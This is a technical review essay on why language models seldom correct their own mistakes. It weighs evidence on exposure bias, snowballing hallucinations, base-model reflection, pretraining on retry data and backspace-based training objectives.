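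These results are the strongest evidence here against next-token training itself, but they are limited. Writing the path backward solved the problem without changing the objective, so the failure comes from the objective and the order of the text together. A model that worked backward in its notes before answering would have the same advantage. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. The task also tests planning, and gives the model no chance to take back a wrong first step.

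Exposure bias isn't specific to pretraining either, since supervised fine-tuning has the same mismatch between training and generation. Reinforcement learning avoids it by training the model on its own responses.

### Snowballing errors

If exposure bias matters, a model that has made one mistake should go on to make further mistakes that it would otherwise avoid. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this in two early chat models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, asking whether a number was prime (it always was), whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had), and whether 12 listed flights connected two cities (they never did).

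When a model answered wrongly, it then justified its answer with a false claim. GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 was not prime because it equaled 13 × 745. The experimenters asked the same model about the false claim separately in a new session, for instance whether 9677 was divisible by 13. The table gives the share of questions each model got wrong and the share of its false claims that it then recognized as false.

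| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims recognized | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 64.1% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |

Zhang and colleagues report that, on average, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognized 87%. (They print 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators, but their counts, 98 out of 153, give the 64.1% in the table, which would lower ChatGPT's average to about 66%.) These rates cover only false claims, so a model inclined to answer "no" would score well. That inclination could explain part of the result on prime numbers, but it is a less convincing explanation for senators and flights, where the models had wrongly answered "yes" the first time.

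So the models often knew enough to reject what they had written. Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the models answering before they reasoned. Both models gave "Yes" or "No" as the first token more than 95% of the time, but these questions need more steps than a model can carry out within a single token. Each model then had to explain an answer it had already given. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors again involved a claim that it could recognize as false.

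Zhang and colleagues think exposure bias is the likely cause. Their experiment can't confirm this, because it tested two post-trained models and no base model. They also expected models tuned to follow instructions to be especially prone to answering first and explaining later. Post-training could therefore have led the models to answer too soon, while pretraining led them to stay consistent with that answer.

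*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a follow-up, measured the effect in longer answers by checking the individual claims in models' responses against the web. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. Chakrabarti concludes that mistakes snowball faster in bigger models.

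That is true of the ratio, but the larger models were still more accurate. As the models grew, the chance that a supported claim was followed by an unsupported one fell from 74% to 29%. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives the chance that an unsupported claim was followed by another, which fell from about 80% to about 50%.

A model could also make both errors because the whole topic is difficult, without one causing the other. Chakrabarti addressed this by using only responses that contained both kinds of claim, and then by intervening where a model's predictions diverged sharply from a stronger model's. The intervention reduced the spread of the disagreement while keeping its average fixed, and it cut unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74%. This suggests that what happens during generation affects later errors, although the intervention used the stronger model's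 probabilities and may have brought in some of its knowledge.

A model can also return to true statements without correcting a false one. In an essay made of separate facts, it can follow a false claim with a true one and leave the first uncorrected. But it can recover from an error in a chain of calculations only by going back to it. In the pencil problem, the subtraction was correct, but the answer was wrong because the product before it was wrong.

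### A spectral theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical account of how errors spread. They represent an error as a small disturbance to a model's internal state $h$ and multiply together the effects of $T$ steps of generation:

$$F_T = J_T \cdots J_2\, J_1$$

The matrix $J_t$ describes how a small change in the state at one token affects the state at the next. The spectral radius of $F_T$, written $\rho$, indicates whether a disturbance would grow or die out if $F_T$ were applied to it repeatedly. A model has the blind spot if it corrects a user's error but not the same error of its own. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that this happens exactly when $\rho \geq 1$.

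The proof's assumptions don't fit how language models work. It assumes that the state at each token is the state at the previous token plus an update. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, such updates are added from layer to layer at a single token, and information passes between tokens by other routes. The proof also assumes the difference it was meant to explain, because it treats a user's error as tokens in the prompt and the model's own error as a disturbance inside the network. But when a model writes 398, the 398 becomes an input token too.

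In another theorem, Petrova and Vejsiu state that a correction marker such as "Wait" works if its effect on the internal state exceeds $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. In the proof, they derive the opposite condition, that the effect must be *below* this value, and then reverse it. As they acknowledge, the threshold is zero or negative when $\rho$ is 1 or more, so it rules nothing out. Yet this is the range in which they say the blind spot occurs. To account for the known effect of "Wait", they use $\rho = 0.95$, where their theory predicts no blind spot.

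The tests don't look independent of the findings they are supposed to explain. Petrova and Vejsiu report an average blind spot of 64.5% without any intervention and 6.9% with "Wait". An earlier study by Ken Tsui found the same 64.5% average across 14 models and a reduction of 89.3% with "Wait", which works out to 6.9%. Petrova and Vejsiu say they tested four text models, but the rates they list for those four (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average 35.7%. It is also odd that they describe the measured size of their method's improvement as consistent with a "guideline for theoretical papers".

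Even if the theory were sound, it would provide little evidence that next-token prediction is the cause. The spectral radius is a property of a trained network, and in principle many objectives could produce the same value. Petrova and Vejsiu blame the failure on supervised fine-tuning with error-free examples and say reinforcement learning fixes it, which would put the cause in post-training.

### The missing corrections

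The suggestion that error-free text is to blame doesn't depend on this mathematics. People usually fix their mistakes before they publish. Someone who writes 17 × 24 = 398 in a draft textbook may find the error and print 408. A model's training text then includes the correct product, but not the mistake or the author noticing it. Some mistakes do get into print, but the text after them usually continues without correcting them.

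*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a commenter, Razied, who gives an example from chess. A model analyzing a game writes that the queen has been captured when it has not. Chess books rarely make that mistake, so the model has seen few examples of what should come next, and it continues as if the capture had happened. Razied says that the model would have learned to return to the truth if its training data had contained many of its own mistakes followed by corrections, and that the problem therefore does not come from autoregression.

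The loss function supports this. Suppose that after a certain kind of mistake, a share $c$ of the training texts continue with a correction, and the model gives a correction probability $q$. Its average loss at that point is

$$-\,c\log q - (1-c)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $q = c$. If 2% of such mistakes are followed by a correction, the ideal next-token predictor corrects 2% of them. If the figure were 20%, it would correct 20%. In the recovery table above, that is the difference between being on track 67% of the time and 95% of the time. The objective is the same in both cases, so the fault is in the data.

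A model can also learn different rates of self-correction for different kinds of text. Corrections are presumably more common in transcripts of people thinking aloud than in textbooks. A base model might therefore correct itself when its prompt looks like a transcript but not when it looks like a textbook, so a failure under one prompt does not show that the model lacks the ability. Forum threads also contain many corrections, but often one person is correcting another, which may not teach a model to correct itself.

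Imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert, has the same problem. A driving program trained only on good driving hasn't learned what to do once it has drifted toward the edge of the road. In DAgger, a well-known remedy, the program drives, an expert says what to do in the situations it gets into, and those answers are added to its training data. Razied thinks the equivalent for language models would require a dataset many times the size of the internet, with people writing the corrections.

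That estimate is probably too pessimistic. The post's author replies that a model only has to learn to correct small deviations, since it can then stop a mistake before it leads to others. People also don't have to write every example by hand, because a model can generate its own mistakes and, in arithmetic, a program can supply the right answers. Zhang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on examples that give a wrong solution, then an apology, then the correct solution. Adding corrections to the pretraining text would test the argument more directly.

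Fine-tuning on polished solutions adds more text without corrections, so both sides can accept this argument and disagree only about which stage's data matters more.

### Taking one's own inventions for news

The blogger nostalgebraist has proposed an explanation that involves both stages. It starts with pretraining. People outside the model wrote its training text, so any part of that text may contain new information about the world, and the model learns to treat it that way. Suppose a document by a physics professor calls some unfamiliar method the gold standard in the field. A reader can conclude that the method exists, that specialists use it and that it probably works well. A language model can predict the rest of the document better if it draws the same conclusions.

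This habit can cause errors during generation. If the model invents a method and calls it the gold standard, those words give it no new information, because it produced them itself. But it has learned to treat text as evidence, so it may go on to describe the method's advantages as if a reliable source had reported them.

Post-training then makes the supposed author more reliable, because developers want accurate, competent answers and train the model to write as an expert would. An expert who knew the answer would not first give a wrong one, so the kind of text the model is imitating would have little need for retractions.

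A small calculation shows how the two stages could combine. Suppose a model's own arithmetic leaves it 90% sure that 17 × 24 is not 398. It then reads "17 × 24 = 398" in its context. For simplicity, assume that a writer who gets the product wrong always writes 398. If the model takes the writer to be right 70% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.21$$

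so the model should still think that 398 is probably wrong. If it takes the writer to be an expert who is right 99% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.92, and the model should accept 398 in spite of its own arithmetic. If it recognized that it had written the 398 itself, on no new evidence, it should stay at 0.1.

In this account, pretraining teaches the model to treat what it reads as evidence, which is its only reason to believe its own inventions. Post-training makes it trust the writer more, so it believes those inventions more strongly, at least when the prompt did not already suggest an expert. Even so, nostalgebraist expects the model to fail to correct itself only if post-training does not clearly teach it otherwise.

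Training a model to say "I don't know" at the right times is harder than training it to give correct answers, because the people who write the examples have to know which questions the model can answer as well as what is true. If they write a confident, correct answer to a question the model can't answer, the example teaches it to sound confident when it is guessing.

The account is plausible and fits the snowballing results, but exposure bias alone fits them too. Unlike exposure bias, this account predicts that a base model will retract a mistake more readily when it is continuing a careless student's notes than when it is continuing a professor's textbook. It also predicts that a post-trained model will behave as if it were always continuing the textbook, and will therefore retract its mistakes less often than the base model it came from. Testing these predictions requires base models,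 which the 2023 snowballing experiments did not include.

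## What models can correct before any post-training

Base models can correct some errors, including a few of their own. DeepSeek had reported that its R1 model developed reflection, the habit of reexamining its own reasoning, through reinforcement learning. That report led Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI to test whether base models could already correct errors, in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). They tested 40 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The models had 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters, and the most heavily trained checkpoint had used about 700 times as much computation as the least trained one.

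### Injected errors and own errors

Shah and colleagues used six sets of questions. Two are grade-school word problems (GSM8K and a cleaned-up version, GSM8K-Platinum), and two ask for the input or the output of a short Python function (CRUXEval). The other two are trivia questions (TriviaQA) and mixed puzzles in logic, language and math (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH).

In one test, the model received a question and a solution with an injected error. For the word problems, DeepSeek-V3 turned a correct solution into a short program, altered the program in one of seven ways, such as changing an operation or leaving out a step, and turned the result back into prose. For the trivia questions, the error was a misleading passage with a wrong answer. In the other test, the model received a wrong solution it had written itself. In both tests, the experimenters added "Wait," after the solution and let the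 model continue.

In one word problem, a man gets 80% off a $400 radiator and pays a mechanic for three hours at $50 an hour. The injected solution had both costs right, $80 and $150, but gave the total as $80. After "Wait," a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint less than a tenth of the way through pretraining generated a question about what it had done wrong, an answer that it had forgotten the mechanic, and the correct total of $230.

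The table shows how many of the 40 checkpoints corrected at least one error in each set. It also shows how closely two rates followed the logarithm of pretraining computation, on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

| Questions | Checkpoints correcting an injected error | Checkpoints correcting an own error | Correlation: injected errors corrected | Correlation: own errors corrected | Correlation: own errors acknowledged |
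|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 40 | 35 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| CRUXEval, input | 31 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CRUXEval, output | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 40 | 28 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 40 | 26 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 40 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

Pairing 40 checkpoints with six sets gives 240 combinations. The checkpoint corrected at least one injected error in 231 of them and at least one of its own errors in 154.

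Making at least one correction is easy in a large set of errors. A model that corrected one error in a thousand would almost certainly correct at least one of the 9,070 errors injected into GSM8K. The largest model made only 68 errors of its own on GSM8K, and at the same rate it would have about a 7% chance of correcting any. So the drop from 231 to 154 comes partly from the difference in set size. Shah and colleagues write that models showed some self-correction in about 64.2% of "task attempts", but that figure is the 154 of 240 cases with at least one correction. Individual errors were corrected much less often, and the researchers acknowledge the "rarity" of self-reflection in this test.

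As pretraining continued, models became steadily better at overcoming injected errors, with an average correlation of 0.76. For the models' own errors, the average correlation was about 0.36, and on TriviaQA there was almost no relationship.

The models' own errors were also harder to correct because of how the questions were chosen. To compare checkpoints on the same questions, Shah and colleagues kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly. Many of the injected errors were in problems that the model could have solved unaided. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the model having written the error itself. The improvement on injected errors is also ambiguous, because a model that gets better at word problems can ignore the faulty solution and solve the problem from scratch.

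### Acknowledging an error without fixing it

Shah and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 judge whether each response explicitly acknowledged a mistake. The judge missed between a quarter and two fifths of the acknowledgments that people found, but those it did report were almost always correct. Models acknowledged their own errors more often with more pretraining, and this trend was much more consistent (average correlation of 0.72) than the trend in fixing them.

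Shah and colleagues take this to mean that models learn to notice their errors before they learn to fix them. But, as in Li's detection test, every solution was wrong, so a model that had only learned to object after "Wait," would seem to detect every error. To rule this out, the experiment would have needed to include correct solutions followed by "Wait,".

Some of the published responses suggest that this problem is real. One injected solution falsely claimed that a Python function removed the last character of its result. A 32-billion-parameter checkpoint objected that the function was wrong because it *should* remove the last character, and kept the wrong answer.

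A right final answer doesn't guarantee a sound correction either. In another problem, Toby has to be at the airport in 60 minutes. He needs 30 minutes to finish a book and 10 to get there, so he will be 20 minutes early. A 13-billion-parameter checkpoint first answered 30, the reading time. After "Wait," it corrected for the missing journey by subtracting 10 from 30, which gave 20. This answer is correct only because the time left after reading also happens to be 30 minutes.

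### What the word "Wait" does

To find out how much the trigger mattered, Shah and colleagues repeated the GSM8K-Platinum test with no trigger and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Even with no trigger, models overcame more injected errors as pretraining went on. They did much better when the text admitted a mistake. With "Wait," alone, their accuracy fell in between, and it closely followed

$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{mistake}} + (1-e)\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{none}}$$

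Here $e$ is the share of responses that acknowledged an error after "Wait,", $\text{acc}_{\text{mistake}}$ is accuracy when the text admits a mistake, and $\text{acc}_{\text{none}}$ is the share of problems solved with no trigger and no acknowledged error. Suppose a checkpoint solves 60% of the problems after "I made a mistake" and 10% with no trigger. If "Wait," leads it to acknowledge an error 40% of the time, its accuracy should be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%, or 30%.

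So once a base model had acknowledged an error, it did about as well as if the prompt had told it there was one. One thing more pretraining changed was how often "Wait," led to an acknowledgment. This fits the earlier suggestion that deciding to revise is a separate step from repair. The experimenters also supplied part of the correction. "I made a mistake" is outside information about the answer, and even "Wait," is a strong hint, because in most writing it introduces a problem.

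### How often base models reflect unprompted

Without such a hint, reflection can be very rare. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, gave 500 competition math problems to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, and searched its answers for phrases such as "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider". Only 0.6% of the answers contained one, or about three in 500. For a version of the model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek R1, the figure was almost 100%. (Researchers who study reinforcement learning have found similar phrases in other base models before that training began.)

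Zhu and colleagues then had the base model continue the fine-tuned model's reasoning from the point where the fine-tuned model wrote "wait". The base model now produced a reflective phrase 18.6% of the time. They conclude that it has a hidden capacity for reflection.

The base model may just have been matching the style, since "wait" is a likely next word when someone is thinking aloud, whether or not they have made a mistake. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the base model wrote "wait" where the fine-tuned model had continued without it, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. The keyword count also includes reflections with nothing to correct. In one of their examples, the base model headed a step of its solution "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences".

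*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that whether QwQ, a reasoning model, began its usual self-checking depended on the style of the text it had to continue. The study also found that models not advertised as trained in self-correction could recover from injected errors, and it infers that they have a latent ability to do so. But these models may still have had a great deal of other post-training, so the finding is weaker evidence about base models.

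### Internal signs of reflection

Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' internal states at the token just before "wait" with their states at identical tokens, such as full stops, that no reflection followed. In a two-dimensional projection, the two groups of states formed separate clusters in both the base model and the fine-tuned one, and the separation grew clearer in later layers.

Some separation between the clusters is unavoidable, because a language model computes the next token from its state at the current token. If it assigns "wait" a high probability after one full stop and a low probability after another, its states at the two full stops must differ. The clusters therefore show that the base model's states differ according to whether "wait" is a plausible next word, but not that the model has detected an error.

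A more demanding test is to change the states and see what happens. Zhu and colleagues subtracted the average non-reflective state from the average reflective state, which gave a direction $v$. They then adjusted each state $h$ during generation:

$$\hat h = h + \alpha\, v\, \langle h, v\rangle$$

The brackets denote the inner product, which measures how far the state already points along $v$. The strength of the push is $\alpha$. The comparison method adds "wait" to short answers to force the models to continue. The table gives the percentage of problems the two base models solved.

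| Base model and test | No change | Added "wait" | Steered toward reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, competition math | 27.5 | 29.6 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, competition math | 44.8 | 46.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 (harder math) | 3.9 | 5.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA (graduate-level science) | 16.2 | 16.9 | 14.8 |

Steering helped far more than adding the word, at least in math, and it did so without any training. This is good evidence that these base models could reason better than they normally did. It is weaker evidence about self-correction, because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy and length but not how many errors the steered models fixed. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers to the competition problems roughly doubled in length, and it may have done better simply by working more carefully. (They present Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which also improved, as another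 pretrained model, but it has had post-training.)

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a feature, a recurring pattern of internal activity, that flagged incorrect programs in a model both before and after instruction tuning. The feature's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught, was 0.821 in the base model and 0.772 in the tuned one.

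The base model's programs failed about 70% of the time and the tuned model's about 62%. At those rates, calling every program wrong would score 0.82 and 0.76, so the feature was hardly better than a constant guess unless the test used a different mix of programs. Steering the models toward correct code had a statistically significant but small effect, with correction rates of 4.0% and 2.9%.

### The contrary evidence from moral self-correction

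Research on bias and toxicity seems to point the other way. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters after varying amounts of RLHF. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the model has to say which of them is uncomfortable with the phone. Nothing in the text indicates which, so the correct answer is "Unknown".

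Asking the largest model to avoid stereotypes reduced its bias score by about 43%, and having it first reason about how to avoid them reduced the score by 84%. The effect appeared at 22 billion parameters and grew with model size. More RLHF also reduced bias, most when the prompt asked for an unbiased answer.

In a test about law school admissions, more RLHF reversed the largest model's racial bias when it was asked to ignore race. After 50 training steps, the model was 15 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white one, and after 1,000 steps it was 10 points more likely. In a third test, on gendered pronouns, the amount of RLHF made no clear difference.

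These results show that RLHF can strengthen the response to such instructions. They don't show that pretraining alone fails to produce it, because even the least trained model had received 50 steps of RLHF. The size threshold also looks doubtful. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) challenged it, reportedly with a safety-trained model of 3.8 billion parameters.

In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) reach the most direct conclusion, that models do not acquire self-correction during pretraining. They mainly studied Mistral-7B, but also tested Gemma-7B and a version of Llama fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's output. Moral self-correction worked well in Mistral. On ambiguous questions about age, its accuracy rose from 58.6% to 87.0% when it was told to avoid bias and review its answer, and to 99.3% when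 it also wrote out its reasoning.

Liu and colleagues call the ability to self-correct "not innate" because the models did not seem to understand what they were correcting. For four of six kinds of bias, self-correction made Mistral worse at naming the group that a question stereotyped. Mistral also succeeded less often at choosing the less toxic of two of its own responses than at making its responses less toxic.

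But Liu and colleagues chose models for their ability to follow instructions and didn't compare any of them with its base version. Their results can't show what the models lacked after pretraining, since post-training might have weakened their ability to judge their own responses. A model that is poor at detecting its errors may also still be able to correct them, as Li's results for Claude 3 Haiku showed in arithmetic.

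Bias tests may also be weak evidence about reasoning. In Ganguli and colleagues' experiments, the instruction came before the answer, so the model had nothing to revise, and the instruction nearly gave the answer away. A model that learns to choose "Unknown" when a prompt mentions stereotypes will do well on every ambiguous question. It would do badly when the text identifies the right person, but Ganguli and colleagues found that accuracy on those questions stayed high, so the models had learned more than this shortcut. No similar instruction gives away the answer to the pencil problem. A model asked to avoid arithmetic mistakes still has to find the faulty product and work out that 17 × 24 is 408.

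### Why an ability in base models doesn't clear pretraining

The experiments with OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 show that base models can correct some errors, but pretraining may still be to blame when they fail to. A good next-token predictor corrects errors about as rarely as its training text does, and Zhu and colleagues found that corrections were rare. Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 360 of the 500 competition problems wrong, yet only about three of its answers contained a reflective phrase. Even if all three reflections had fixed an error, the model would have openly corrected fewer than one error in a hundred.

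Shah and colleagues found more direct evidence of a problem that precedes post-training. They gave OLMo-2 checkpoints a word problem with faulty reasoning and compared the probabilities they assigned to the correct answer and to the wrong answer that the reasoning led to. The wrong answer consistently got the higher probability. The snowballing experiments showed a similar tendency in chat models, but the OLMo-2 checkpoints had no post-training.

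However, the preference for the wrong answer shrank as pretraining continued, and it almost vanished in some of the 32-billion-parameter checkpoints. This suggests that next-token prediction alone doesn't create a lasting bias toward consistency. The preference more likely arises because faulty reasoning in ordinary text usually ends in a wrong answer, so a good predictor gives one a high probability. As a model gets better at math, it probably gives more weight to the correct answer.

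These studies also don't show that post-training makes models worse at correcting themselves. To show that, a study would have to find that a model corrects fewer errors after post-training than before, on the same problems and with equally suitable prompts. Shah and colleagues did not make this comparison. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on a reasoning model's output made reflection far more common. Training on short, polished answers could have the opposite effect.

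### Model-written text in pretraining data

A base model may also have learned to correct itself from text that other models wrote. Chatbot conversations have spread across the web, and many contain a wrong answer, an objection from the user, and an apology with a new answer. Developers sometimes deliberately add model-written reasoning to the training data, as Ettinger and colleagues did in the midtraining of Olmo 3. A base model trained on such text might write "Wait, I made a mistake" because another model learned to write it in post-training.

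The OLMo-2 results are less exposed to this problem than most. All 40 checkpoints come from the first stage of pretraining, and Shah and colleagues describe the data as "organic web datasets". The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models came out in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek published R1. Their training data therefore can't include R1's long passages of self-checking, though it could include ordinary chatbot transcripts. Zhu and colleagues do not discuss the issue for Qwen2.5, whose pretraining data is not public.

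Chatbot-written text in the pretraining data would complicate both explanations. If base models learned to correct errors from chatbot transcripts, they acquired the ability during pretraining, but the corrections in those transcripts came from post-training. Such text could also have had the opposite effect, since a web full of confident, polished answers would teach a base model to leave its mistakes uncorrected. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by creating all the training text themselves. Some have done so with synthetic mathematics, and probes suggest that the models' internal states reflect some of their errors after pretraining alone.

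## What happens when pretraining itself is changed

If models fail to correct their errors because pretraining text contains few corrections, adding corrections to that text should help. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models*, using small models with the GPT-2 design. A program generated all the training text, so none of it came from chatbots and the researchers knew where every error was.

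### Pretraining on mistakes and their corrections

The training text consists of word problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each of a school's film studios. Each sentence of a solution works out one quantity. All values are whole numbers from 0 to 22, and larger results wrap around, so 17 + 13 gives 7 instead of 30. This keeps the arithmetic easy and makes the order of the steps the main difficulty. The usual mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the others it depends on.

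Ye and colleagues first pretrained models on correct solutions only. They then trained a probe to predict, from a model's internal state just after it had named the next quantity to compute, whether that quantity was ready to be computed. The probe was right 99% of the time across all quantities, but it detected only about 60% of the cases in which the model had started on a quantity too early.

The second figure matters more for self-correction. A model seldom starts too early, and it does so in cases that are confusing to it and therefore also hard for the probe. Still, the probe could often detect from the model's internal state that the model had just made a mistake, even though its training data contained none.

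The next experiment used the probe during generation. Whenever the probe detected a mistake, the program deleted the latest sentence and had the model write another, up to ten times per solution. On problems with 23 operations, which were longer than any in training, accuracy rose from 78% to 80%. If every mistake the probe could catch had led to a correct solution, the gain would have been about 13 points. Much of that gain was probably lost because each rewritten sentence could contain another mistake that the probe missed.

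A perfect detector, which was possible because the program knew the structure of each problem, helped much more. Ye and colleagues describe this as the benefit of raising detection accuracy from 99% to 100%, but on the model's real mistakes, accuracy rose from about 60% to 100%.

They then pretrained new models on retry data, in which a correction comes immediately after a wrong step. Before each sentence of a solution, the program had a fixed chance of inserting a false start, which was the name of a quantity that was not ready and then a special marker meaning "go back". Here is a shortened and reworded example:

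> School daypacks in each dance studio: 17.
> School daypacks in each film studio: *go back*.
> Messenger backpacks in each film studio: 13.
> Film studios at Central High: 17 + 13 = 7.
> School daypacks in each film studio: 12 + 13 + 7 = 9.

The second line starts calculating the number of daypacks in the film studios too early, because that calculation needs the numbers in the third and fourth lines. The last line completes it.

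The loss, model design and number of training tokens all stayed the same. Since false starts use up tokens, the models trained on retry data saw fewer problems. The table gives the percentage of solutions in which every step was correct. The models tested on problems with 23 operations had trained on problems with at most 15, and those tested on 32 had trained on at most 21. For the last three rows, Ye and colleagues added retry data only after error-free pretraining, with a 20% chance of a false start.

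| Training | 23 operations | 32 operations | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining | 77.7 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| Pretraining with 5% chance of a false start | 83.9 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
| Pretraining with 20% chance | 91.6 | 91.7 | 96.2 |
| Pretraining with 50% chance | 93.6 | 93.9 | 97.5 |
| Error-free, then smallest partial fine-tuning | 63.3 | 71.9 | 85.2 |
| Error-free, then best partial fine-tuning | 79.0 | 86.8 | 92.9 |
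| Error-free, then full fine-tuning | 88.3 | 95.6 | 96.9 |

Accuracy rose with the rate of false starts, up to the highest rate tested. Each figure is the best of four results, from two training runs and two ways of generating text, so small differences are unreliable. The 16-point gain on problems with 23 operations is too large to come only from picking the best result.

Training on so many mistakes did not teach the models to make them, apparently because the probability of a mistake is split among many wrong choices. Suppose that at some step two quantities are ready and eight are not, and that the text contains a false start half the time. A good predictor gives each of the two right choices a probability of 25% and each of the eight wrong ones about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely continuation will choose a right one. Ye and colleagues also tried leaving the false starts out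 of the loss, so that the model would learn only from what came after them, but this made little difference to accuracy.

Errors in ordinary text may do more harm than those in Ye and colleagues' data, where the wrong choices were spread evenly, because people tend to make the same few mistakes. If most writers who multiplied 17 by 24 got 398 instead of 408, a model would learn 398 as the most likely answer.

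Some of the gain may come from avoiding mistakes rather than correcting them. With a 20% chance of false starts in training, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Going back that often could account for the higher accuracy, but each false start in the training text also labels a quantity as not ready, which may have taught the models to make fewer mistakes. Blocking the "go back" marker during the test would have helped separate the two effects.

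Even with that uncertainty, the experiment is the best evidence in the dispute so far. A model trained by next-token prediction learned to take back a wrong step and continue correctly, and only the text had changed. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which an ideal predictor corrects mistakes as often as its training text does, because in retry data a correction follows every mistake. The data is therefore a more likely cause of the missing corrections than the loss.

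The experiment also differs greatly from ordinary pretraining. The models were small, and the text was all of one kind, with one type of error. The false starts stopped before any calculation and were corrected immediately. In the pencil problem, by contrast, 398 is a finished result that looks like any other, and the model may have written several more sentences before anything suggests that 398 is wrong.

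Ordinary solutions don't come with labeled mistakes, so Ye and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need them. Their program took a quantity from later in a correct solution and inserted it earlier as a false start, without checking whether it was really too early. With a 10% chance of such fake mistakes, average accuracy was 95.5%, which was better than with error-free training. With a 50% chance, it fell to 74.6%. Some of the "mistakes" were valid steps, so the model was being trained to retract good work, which means overcorrection can come from pretraining data too.

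### Adding corrections after pretraining

The partial fine-tuning in the table is LoRA, a common method that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to some of them. Ye and colleagues tried a wide range of matrix sizes and trained for half to all of the tokens used in pretraining. The smallest versions made the models much worse, and the best raised average accuracy by only about one point. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, raised it by about five points.

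Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should put retry data into pretraining, and they strongly discourage teaching correction by fine-tuning, but their results support a weaker claim. Full fine-tuning worked about as well as pretraining on retry data for the same total number of tokens, though it took a lot of compute. Success seems to have depended on how much of the network could change and how long it trained, rather than on whether it saw corrections from the start. Midtraining on long thinking traces, as in Olmo 3, similarly updates the whole model on new text after most of pretraining.

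LoRA's failure may also be specific to the layers it was applied to. The added matrices changed only the embeddings and part of the attention mechanism. The feed-forward layers, which do much of a transformer's other computation, stayed frozen. Finding a different next step after a mistake may require changes to those layers.

### Training a model to use a backspace

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) instead changes the loss to reduce exposure bias. It treats text generation as imitation learning and gives the model a backspace action that deletes the last token.

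The new loss looks at how often a writer reaches each partial text $s$ and what action $a$ it takes there:

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(a \mid s)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s)$$

Here $p(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ after the text $s$, $P(s_t = s)$ is the probability that the text is $s$ after $t$ actions, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later actions less weight. Training brings the model's $\rho$ closer to that of the data, as measured by the $\chi^2$ divergence. This requires the model to generate text during training. If it writes 398 where the data would have 408, the loss includes the unusual text that follows and is lower for a model that gets back to the usual text. Ordinary next-token training never includes text that follows the model's own mistakes.

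The model also needs examples of the backspace. Cundy and Ermon occasionally inserted a random token into the training text, followed by a backspace to delete it. They could then compare the new loss with next-token training on the same altered text, which separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the data.

They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B rather than changing pretraining. The table gives the share of multiplication questions answered correctly and an English-to-French translation score, both at the higher of two rates of inserted errors.

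| Training | Multiplication | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss, ordinary text | 49% | 31 |
| Next-token loss, text with backspaces | 50% | 34 |
| New loss, text with backspaces | 56% | 36 |

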